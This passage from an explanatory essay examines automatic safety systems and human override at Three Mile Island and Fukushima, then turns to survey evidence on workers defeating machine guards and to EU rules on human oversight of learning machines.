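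The threshold formula shows how sure the crew needed to be that there was no leak before cutting the injection. Suppose that uncovering the core does 1,000 units of harm and overfilling the system, the danger their training had emphasized, does 10. Cutting the injection is then justified only if the probability of a leak is below about 1 percent. Nobody could reasonably have been that confident while the pressure was falling.

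In September 1977, a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection. The event had no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that at full power the core would quite possibly have been uncovered. Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do.

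The commission estimated in 1979 that the metal cladding had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. One study at the time estimated that at most a few tons of fuel might have dissolved into a molten mixture, far less than the amount that had melted, which was later found to be half of the core. The building around the reactor held back almost all of the dangerous material, and according to the NRC, the small releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

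### Cooling without pumps at Fukushima

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers, known as loops A and B. In each loop, steam rises from the reactor into tubes that run through a tank of water. The steam condenses and the water flows back to the reactor by natural circulation. According to the American Nuclear Society, such a tank holds enough water for about eight hours, after which somebody has to refill it.

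Each loop had four isolation valves, two inside the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) and two outside it. They were meant to seal off a broken pipe, which could drain the reactor and release radioactive steam. *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, and *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of a government committee's interim report, explain the logic that closed the valves.

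1. Sensors at a bend in the pipe compare the pressure on the outside of the bend with the pressure on the inside. If the pipe breaks, steam rushes through it and the ratio rises above three.
2. A direct current normally flows through the detection circuit. When the ratio exceeds three, a switch opens and the current stops.
3. A relay in a separate control circuit drops when the current stops, and every valve in the loop receives a signal to close.
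4. Electric motors drive the valves shut.

A flooded power panel stops the current just as a broken pipe does, so it produces the same signal. The designers had set the system to respond to a loss of power as if it were the accident they feared most, as railway engineers do with track circuits.

Closing a valve also takes power, and a valve whose motor loses power stays where it is. The valves' final positions on March 11 therefore depended on which supplies failed first. The panel for the detection circuit was in a basement that flooded. The panel for the control circuit was one floor up and stayed dry, so it could still send the signal to close. The outer valves ran on batteries and took up to 15 seconds to shut. The inner valves ran on alternating current from the diesel generators and took up to 20 seconds. If two panels failed a few seconds apart, that gap could determine whether a valve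 ended up open, partly open or shut.

### Which valves closed

| Valves | Just before the power failed | Afterward, according to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Loop A, inner (1A and 4A) | Open | Unknown |
| Loop A, outer supply valve (2A) | Open | Closed by the logic |
| Loop A, outer return valve (3A) | Closed by operators at 3:34 p.m. | Closed |
| Loop B, inner (1B and 4B) | Open | Very probably open |
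| Loop B, outer supply valve (2B) | Open | Closed by the logic |
| Loop B, outer return valve (3B) | Closed by operators at 3:03 p.m. | Closed |

Nobody has been able to inspect the inner valves directly. A separate inquiry by Japan's parliament, the National Diet, rejected the idea that the logic had closed them, arguing that the batteries charge from the alternating current, so direct current could not have failed first. The Nuclear Regulation Authority answered that water can disable a battery panel while the generators are still running. The sequence is therefore possible, and the flood marks are consistent with it, but the regulator could not establish that it happened.

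Temperature measurements suggest that valves 1A and 4A were partly open. On March 24, water returning to the reactor through loop A was at 135 to 142°C, compared with about 38°C in loop B, so there was some flow through loop A. TEPCO, which ran the plant, also concluded that the two valves had not fully closed.

But the flow was too small to cool the reactor properly. In October 2011 tank A was still 65 percent full, although nobody had refilled it. Its normal level was about 80 percent, and a working condenser would have boiled away much more water. The Science Council of Japan (2017) judged that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from the tsunami onward. The Diet's inquiry instead attributed the failure to hydrogen from the damaged core, which blocked the tubes in its account. The regulator could not rule this out, but a hydrogen blockage would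 explain only the failure to restart the condenser that evening, because the core had to overheat before it released hydrogen.

The table also shows that the condenser was off partly because of the operators, who had been running loop A in short bursts to control the pressure and had closed valve 3A about three minutes before the power failed. Even if every valve had stayed where it was, somebody would have had to reopen 3A. The logic made restarting the condenser harder by closing a second valve in the same loop, and perhaps by nearly closing two more that nobody could reopen without alternating current.

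### Why managers believed the condenser was running

When the power failed, the lamps that showed the valve positions went out. The operators could not remember whether they had left 3A open or closed, and none of them thought of the closing logic. Nobody on the shift had operated the condenser before that day. Older colleagues had told some of them that steam roared out of two vents in the wall when it ran, but nobody went to look for the first two and a half hours.

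The reactor's water level was a better clue. A gauge started working again at 4:42 p.m., and within 14 minutes its reading had dropped by 60 centimeters before going off the scale. At 5:15 engineers in the plant's emergency center calculated that the water would reach the top of the fuel in an hour. A reactor with a working condenser should not lose water at that rate. The operators suspected that the condenser was not working and prepared a diesel fire pump, but nobody in the emergency center or at TEPCO's headquarters in Tokyo inferred this from the falling water level.

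At 6:18 p.m. two lamps came on, showing that valves 2A and 3A were closed. Since 2A should have been open, the operators concluded that the logic had closed it. They opened both valves and saw a little steam above the building, but it soon stopped. They feared that the tank was running dry and that uncooled steam would burst a pipe, so at 6:25 they closed 3A again. According to TEPCO, they also suspected that the inner valves were shut.

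The emergency center heard that the operators had opened the valves. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it did not hear that they had closed one again seven minutes later. Its staff did not ask why the valves had been closed in the first place, or what had cooled the reactor for the previous three hours. When the operators reopened valve 3A at 9:30, the news again seemed to confirm that the condenser was working. The plant's managers worried more about unit 2. At a press conference shortly after 3 a.m. on March 12, a TEPCO managing director still believed that unit 1 had cooling.

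A fire engine first pumped water into the reactor at about 4 a.m., some twelve and a half hours after the power failed. The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2011) concludes that the misjudgment about the condenser delayed both the water and the release of pressure from the containment. It leaves open whether acting sooner would have prevented the hydrogen explosion that wrecked the building that afternoon.

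### When closing is the safe choice

*Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the closing logic "fail-dangerous" in this situation. In other situations, closing the valves is usually right. By the threshold formula, they should close when the probability of a break exceeds K / (K + L), where K is the harm from shutting off the condenser when the pipe is intact and L is the harm from leaving a broken pipe open.

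Suppose L is 100. On an ordinary day the reactor can be cooled in several other ways, so K might be 1, and the valves should close if the probability of a break is above 1 percent. After the tsunami the other cooling systems were gone. If K was also 100, the valves should have closed only if a break was more likely than not. The committee found no sign that the pipe had broken, and the flood fully explained the missing current.

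The logic used the same default in both situations, as the train doors at Kaprun did. Designers could distinguish the two causes of a missing current by using 4 milliamps for the lowest reading, as many industrial instruments do, so that zero can only mean a fault. The valves could then close on a high flow but stay where they were if the sensor lost power. The drawback is that a real break during a power failure would not be isolated until somebody noticed it.

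The computer on the Cambrian line should have treated missing data as a danger, as the designers at Fukushima had made their system do. That default works for a train because stopping is nearly always an acceptable response. The Fukushima system responded by shutting off a reactor's cooling, which is not an acceptable default.

### Who may interrupt a protective action

The main American standard for reactor safety systems, IEEE 603, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun. An operator must then take a deliberate step to return the system to normal. Operators must also be able to start the automatic actions by hand from the control room, in case the automatic system misses something.

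This completion rule predates the Three Mile Island accident, since an earlier standard, IEEE 279, contained it by 1971. It would not have stopped Frederick from reducing the flow of water. The rule is mainly meant to ensure that pumps and valves finish their sequence even if the signal that starts them is brief, and IEEE 603 expressly lets designers provide for deliberate intervention. The pumps had also started and the water was flowing before he intervened, so the sequence was arguably complete.

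At Fukushima, the same rule, that a protective action must run to completion, made recovery harder. The signal to close the valves stayed in force until somebody pressed a reset button, and until then it also blocked the automatic signal that would have opened the condenser when the reactor's pressure rose. Isolating a broken pipe and cooling the reactor are both protective actions, and the rule sets no priority between them.

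A second kind of rule gives operators time to find out what is happening before they have to act. Under the German 30-minute concept, which also dates from the 1970s, automatic systems must be able to control the accidents a plant is designed for without any operator action in the first half hour. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, but designers elsewhere use similar periods.

At Three Mile Island, Frederick acted after four and a half minutes. Within the next 16 minutes, an alarm signaled water on the floor of the reactor building, a safety disc burst on the tank that was collecting the leak, and instruments near the core gave abnormal readings. A crew that had waited half an hour would have had all three signs before deciding. The actual crew did not understand the signs when they came, perhaps partly because it had already settled on an explanation. The concept makes action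 unnecessary for a time but does not by itself forbid it.

Unit 1's condenser could in principle have run for far longer, since its tanks held enough water for at least six hours, but only if its valves stayed open. By one estimate, core damage began at about 6 p.m., less than two and a half hours after the power failed and shortly before the operators first reopened the valves.

The third rule, the American regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from its license conditions in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action appears adequate. A licensed senior operator must approve the step beforehand. The NRC adopted the rule in 1983, among the changes that followed Three Mile Island. It resembles Billings's case for letting a person make the final decision, because nobody can write license conditions for every emergency.

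The most direct response to Frederick's decision came in April 1979, within weeks of the accident, when the NRC told plants that operators must not override automatic safety systems unless leaving them on would be unsafe. For reactors like the one at Three Mile Island, it also set conditions for reducing the injection. One option was to wait until the injection had run for 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. Plants also had to install instruments that directly showed whether relief valves were open.

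Fukushima left all three older principles in place and mainly changed what a plant must be able to do without power. According to the IAEA, the operators of unit 1 had no procedure for losing both alternating and direct current, and their emergency manuals were written for working instruments. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to cool their cores through a long loss of alternating current, using portable equipment if necessary, and in 2019 it made this a permanent regulation. The regulation's basic scenario is still milder than what happened at unit 1, where the batteries failed too. Japan's 2013 standards made measures against severe accidents compulsory, which had previously been voluntary for companies.

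### Each lesson applied to the other accident

At Three Mile Island, a ban on overriding automatic safety systems would have saved the core, but operators would still have had to intervene in other ways. The automatic systems could not have closed the backup valve or reopened the two valves that were blocking the emergency feedwater, which Faust found closed eight minutes into the accident.

At Fukushima, a ban on operator override would not have helped. The operators overrode the condenser that afternoon, stopping both loops 11 minutes after they had started automatically. TEPCO says the reactor was cooling faster than the limit of 55°C an hour, while some operators told the Diet's inquiry that they were checking for a leak. If a ban had kept the condenser running, the control logic would still have closed the outer valves when the tsunami flooded the plant, and the ban would then have kept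 the operators from reopening them.

Fukushima does not establish that people must always be free to overrule the machine. Operators at Three Mile Island had that freedom, and their intervention led to the core melting. At Fukushima, the operators had the authority to open the valves, but for most of the afternoon they had no electrical power to move them and no indication of their position. They also lacked experience with the condenser. When they could finally open the valves, they closed one again after seven minutes because they mistakenly thought the tank was nearly empty.

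The NRC's 1979 conditions work better than either lesson because they depend on the state of the reactor. When Frederick cut the flow, the injection had run for two and a half of the required 20 minutes and the coolant was a minute away from boiling, so he would have met neither condition. The conditions would still have allowed an operator to reduce an injection that the reactor did not need.

Such a rule requires a measurement that people can trust. Unit 1 lacked one for most of the afternoon, but it did have 14 minutes of readings that showed the water level falling. At 5:12 p.m. the plant's superintendent ordered staff to prepare to inject water with fire engines, but according to the IAEA, nobody took specific steps to do so until early the next morning. There is also no evidence that anyone prepared that day to lower the reactor's pressure, which was too high for either the fire engines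 or the diesel pump to push water in. If the procedures had required staff to treat a falling water level as proof that the condenser had failed, whatever anyone believed about its valves, staff would have had good reason to start both jobs at about 5 p.m.

Both crews also made the mistake of protecting equipment at the expense of cooling the core. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the injection to keep the system from overfilling, and later stopped the main pumps because the shaking might damage them. At Fukushima, they closed the condenser for fear of bursting a pipe. The pipe was the most serious of these concerns because a break could have released radioactive steam outside the containment, but by 6:25 p.m. the fuel was probably already overheating.

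## Machine guards and emergency stops: how often people defeat them, and the EU's new rules

Lathes, presses and industrial robots have simpler protections than reactors. An interlocked guard stops the machine automatically when opened, but an emergency stop works only if somebody sees the danger in time to press a red button.

On a simple guard, a door operates a switch that carries current while the door is shut. If the door opens or a wire is cut, the circuit breaks and the dangerous movement stops. If a spindle takes several seconds to stop, a lock keeps the door shut until then. A light curtain, which needs no door, stops the machine when somebody breaks one of its beams.

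Workers sometimes make these devices ineffective, which safety engineers call defeating them. This is a form of bypass, as when Tangmere's crews opened the valve that cut off their train protection. Accident investigations can't show how common the practice is, so German accident insurers tried to estimate it for ordinary factories.

### What the red button must do

The international standard ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to work at all times and to take priority over all other commands. The stop must not interfere with functions that protect people, such as opening a pair of rollers to free a trapped hand. Releasing the button afterward must not restart the machine, so somebody has to give a separate start command.

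The stop must not create a new hazard either. If the power simply goes off, a magnetic gripper drops its load, and a heavy saw blade that the motor could have braked keeps spinning. Engineers distinguish three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts it.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

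An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. Category 2 is not allowed because it leaves the machine powered, so the machine could move again.

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop button supplements guards and may not replace them. EU machinery law does not require a button if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not stop the machine any sooner.

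### Asking the people who inspect machines

A full count of defeated guards was not feasible, because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies, and a company that expects an inspector can restore its guards before the visit. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used two questionnaires instead. The short one had 940 respondents in 2004, many of whom filled it in at training courses. About 65 percent of respondents were insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists. Inspectors used the longer one to describe 202 machines with a defeated guard.

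On average, respondents to the short questionnaire estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14.11 percent of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 22.72 percent. The total is 36.8 percent, which most accounts round to 37. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organization, publishes the appendix containing these averages.

This is an average of opinions that varied widely. For permanently defeated devices, the standard deviation was 14.54 percentage points, larger than the average. Company safety specialists put the total at 32 percent and inspectors at 38 percent.

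Later accounts have made the number sound firmer than it is. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) presents the 37 percent as something the study showed. The slides of *A survey on bypassing protective devices and guards in Poland* swap the figure's two parts, so that 23 percent of devices appear as permanently defeated. This matters because a permanently defeated guard also endangers people who don't know it has been defeated.

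The estimate for accidents is even weaker. Respondents attributed 24.78 percent of machine accidents to defeated devices, but the Polish slides also cite a British analysis of 100 accident reports that found 12.4 percent. Even with such a small sample, the true British share is unlikely to exceed about 20 percent. The German insurers recorded some 677,000 nonfatal machine accidents from 1996 to 2000, or at least 135,000 a year. A quarter of those would be about 34,000 a year. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives a more recent German figure of roughly 10,000 injuries a year. Machine accidents may have become rarer in the meantime, but the 2004 respondents probably also guessed too high.

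### Twelve minutes' work

The reasons for defeating guards are better established than the percentages, because the two questionnaires agree on the reasons. Of the 1,605 reasons given in the short questionnaire, 43 percent concerned saving time, pressure to perform or higher output. Convenience and poorly designed machines or guards were also common. On the 202 machines, the most serious complaint about the guards was that they blocked the view of the work.

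Defeating a guard took 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody had to buy or make anything to do it. A worker could bridge the switch, unscrew it, or plug in a loose copy of the metal tongue normally fixed to the door. If a machine jams 20 times a shift and the guard adds one minute to each repair, a worker who defeats the guard recovers the 12 minutes before the shift ends.

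In 69 percent of cases, workers did not restore the guard for automatic operation, although nearly all of them could have done so quickly. Fifty-eight percent of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so they were not especially old. In 19 cases the manufacturer's technicians had shown the customer how to defeat the guard, and ten machines came with the means to do it, such as a code or a key.

Operators also saw little danger in the defeated guard, rating the risk at 2.53 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues attribute this to experience, since a person who has done something a thousand times without harm comes to regard it as safe.

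A rough calculation shows how misleading that experience can be. If one in 100,000 entries past a defeated guard leads to an injury, an operator who goes in 20 times a shift, 220 shifts a year, will be hurt on average about once in 23 years, while a plant with 100 such operators will have four or five injuries a year. The operator and the inspector can therefore both be accurately describing what they have seen.

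### The second German survey

The insurers' research institute repeated its survey between 2020 and 2022, and 839 people answered. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* puts the share of machines with a defeated safeguard at 27.2 percent, of which 10 percent were permanent cases. In wood and metal companies the share was 39.6 percent.

These numbers cannot be compared with the 37 percent, because the first survey was about devices and the second was about machines. Suppose every machine has three guards. If workers in wood and metal companies have defeated one guard on each affected machine, 13 percent of all guards are defeated, but if they have defeated all three, the figure is 40 percent. The newer result could therefore mean a large improvement since 2004 or none. Of the respondents, 57 percent believed that the practice had declined over the previous ten years and 19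 percent believed that it had grown.

The institute recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, so those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Just over half of respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33 percent of machines, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere. The accident rate was 36.8 percent in the tolerant companies and 17.9 percent in the others.

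DGUV sees this as evidence of managers' influence. That is plausible, but accidents also tend to reveal what managers knew, which would produce part of the pattern. Company size also complicates the comparison, because small companies had more tolerant managers and more defeated machines.

### A robot cell in Alabama

People most often defeat safeguards when finding and clearing faults, which 63 percent of the respondents named, followed by setting up and repairs. All three tasks require somebody to get close to a machine that may still have power.

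On June 18, 2016, a production line stopped at Ajin USA, a car parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, who was 20, went into the robot's enclosure with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot started suddenly and crushed her.

The American workplace regulator, OSHA, found that the company had let workers enter the cell without shutting down the machinery and securing its energy sources. In this procedure, called lockout, each person who goes in normally padlocks the power switch and keeps the key. OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.5 million against Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over her death and had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution.

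OSHA based its case on the missing lockout, not on a bridged switch, but people skip lockout for much the same reason they defeat guards. Four people have to fetch padlocks and shut down a line to fix a fault they may expect to clear in a minute.

### Designing out the reason to defeat a guard

European standards used to concentrate on making interlocks hard to trick. Apfeld and colleagues quote one, EN 1088, under which a worker must not be able to defeat a switch by hand or with a handy object such as a screw, a coin or a key. Its successor, ISO 14119, also makes the designer responsible for the worker's motive. In outline, the designer has to:

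1. list every task on the machine, including setting up, clearing faults and cleaning, along with the operating modes available for it;
2. check whether a worker can do each task with the guard working, and whether defeating the guard would make it faster, easier or more precise;
3. change the machine, or add an operating mode, wherever defeating the guard would bring such an advantage;
4. make defeat harder if some incentive remains, for example by hiding the switch, coding its counterpart so that a spare won't work, or having the controls check that the switch opens when it should.

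The third step matters most because Apfeld and colleagues found that no safe way of doing the job existed for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the machines whose guards people had defeated for automatic operation or setting up. A better switch on those machines would only have made the work impossible, as the temperature interlock did at the Bayer plant.

EU machinery law allows a special mode for work with the guard open. This mode must disable all other modes, let the machine move only while the worker holds down a control, reduce the speed or force, and prevent the machine's sensors from triggering a dangerous movement. That last condition would have mattered in a cell like the one at Ajin. Robot standards cap the reduced speed at 250 millimeters per second, so the arm takes at least four seconds to travel a meter.

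Designers can now use tools to assess the incentive to bypass a safeguard. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* offers an app for this, and *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a similar tool, which its developers revised after visiting companies. The developers consider a manager to lack commitment if he or she either orders a bypass or ignores one.

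The weak point of ISO 14119 is that the designer assesses the incentive to defeat a guard before anyone has worked with the machine. A designer who expects one jam a day will find little incentive, but operators will have a strong one if the customer's material jams 20 times a shift. Buyers could report this back, but more than half of the companies in the 202 cases had not considered what operators and maintenance staff wanted when buying the machine.

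### EU rules for machines that learn

In the second survey, 72 percent of respondents said intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part, would help most to keep people from defeating guards. Such a guard can let the worker continue until there is real danger, which removes much of the reason to defeat it. If it relies on machine learning, however, its behavior may change after the manufacturer has tested it.

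The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), limits machines whose control systems develop their own behavior. Such a machine must not act beyond the task and space its manufacturer has defined. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if that could cause danger, even while the machine is learning. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The safety software must record data on its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

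The ban on dangerous changes by operators prohibits a new kind of bypass, one done without physical tampering. A camera that learned from corrections could gradually stop reacting to people if annoyed workers kept marking its stops as mistakes. The duty to keep the machine correctable is vaguer, since the correction could be a command from the operator or a software update from the manufacturer a week later.

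The European Parliament lists safety components that use machine learning and change their own behavior among six categories of higher-risk products that an independent body must assess. It is unclear whether this category includes a camera that the manufacturer trained before sale but that no longer learns. Industry associations complained of ambiguous provisions and, in the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), asked for more time.

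They did not get it. A 2026 note from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. Its relation to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, did change in July 2026.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that stops it in a safe state. The article was due to apply directly to machinery with AI in its safety components, but it no longer will under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

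| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behavior |
| December 2, 2027 | Article 14 for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Article 14 for AI in certain other regulated products; latest date for equivalent rules on machinery |

The European Commission must add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the effect of these rules will depend on what the Commission writes. For about a year and a half, a learning machine will therefore have to stay within its limits, remain correctable and have an ordinary emergency stop, but the detailed oversight duties will not yet bind its manufacturer.

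The list that the Commission has to carry over omits one duty, in Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires companies that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The omission is logical because the Machinery Regulation governs products, and employers still have general duties under workplace safety law. But the German surveys suggest that what managers allow on the shop floor matters as much as what the manufacturer delivers.

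### Does a stop button help when the guard is off?

Let d be the share of dangerous entries at which somebody has defeated the guard, and let s be the share of those in which a person presses the emergency stop in time. If the guard otherwise always works, the protection fails in

d × (1 − s)

of all dangerous entries. With d at 50 percent and no button, it fails half the time. A button that somebody presses in time in 30 percent of emergencies lowers this to 35 percent. A redesign that cuts defeating to 10 percent of entries lowers it to 10 percent without any button, and a button alone would have to succeed 80 percent of the time to do as well.

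Such a rate seems unlikely for sudden movements. A robot arm moving at two meters per second covers two meters in the second or so that a bystander needs to react, and the person inside the cell may not be able to reach a button. Operators would also have to expect trouble, but only 9 percent of those on the 202 machines considered the danger high or very high.

Unlike a guard, an emergency stop button never interrupts work, so workers have little reason to disable it. It is useful when danger builds up slowly or when someone is already caught and the machine is still pulling. But it doesn't solve the problem the surveys found, which is that people remove automatic protection because it gets in their way.

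### Should the law require human oversight?

Supporters of a legal duty can point to failures that no designer planned for, such as the closed feedwater valves that an operator found at Three Mile Island. Cruise's remote staff might also have prevented the dragging if the car had waited for them. A machine that learns can develop faults that did not exist when the assessor tested it, and the people working beside it may be the first to notice. They can act only if the manufacturer has given them a working control and a display they can understand. A manufacturer under price pressure may leave these out unless the law requires them.

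There is also substantial evidence against relying on such a duty. Uber's trained operator in Tempe was looking down, and camera reminders did not make drivers in simulators reliable supervisors either. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are largely unable to do what such policies require. Green adds that the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift responsibility away from those who chose it. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

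Green studied decisions by public authorities, where an official usually has minutes or days to reconsider. The objection is stronger for machinery, because a worker beside a robot has about a second.

Both sides are right about different parts of the human oversight duty. Requiring a stop control and a way to correct the machine costs little and rarely does harm, provided the machine has a safe state to stop in. The duty becomes dangerous when a manufacturer relies on the overseer instead of fitting a guard. EU machinery law already forbids this in principle, because it requires manufacturers to design hazards out first, then install guards, and only then rely on instructions and warnings. The Commission could apply the same order when it writes the oversight rules for machinery. It could let manufacturers claim that human oversight reduces risk only if they have tested it with ordinary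 operators, late in a shift, on a machine that has run without trouble for weeks.
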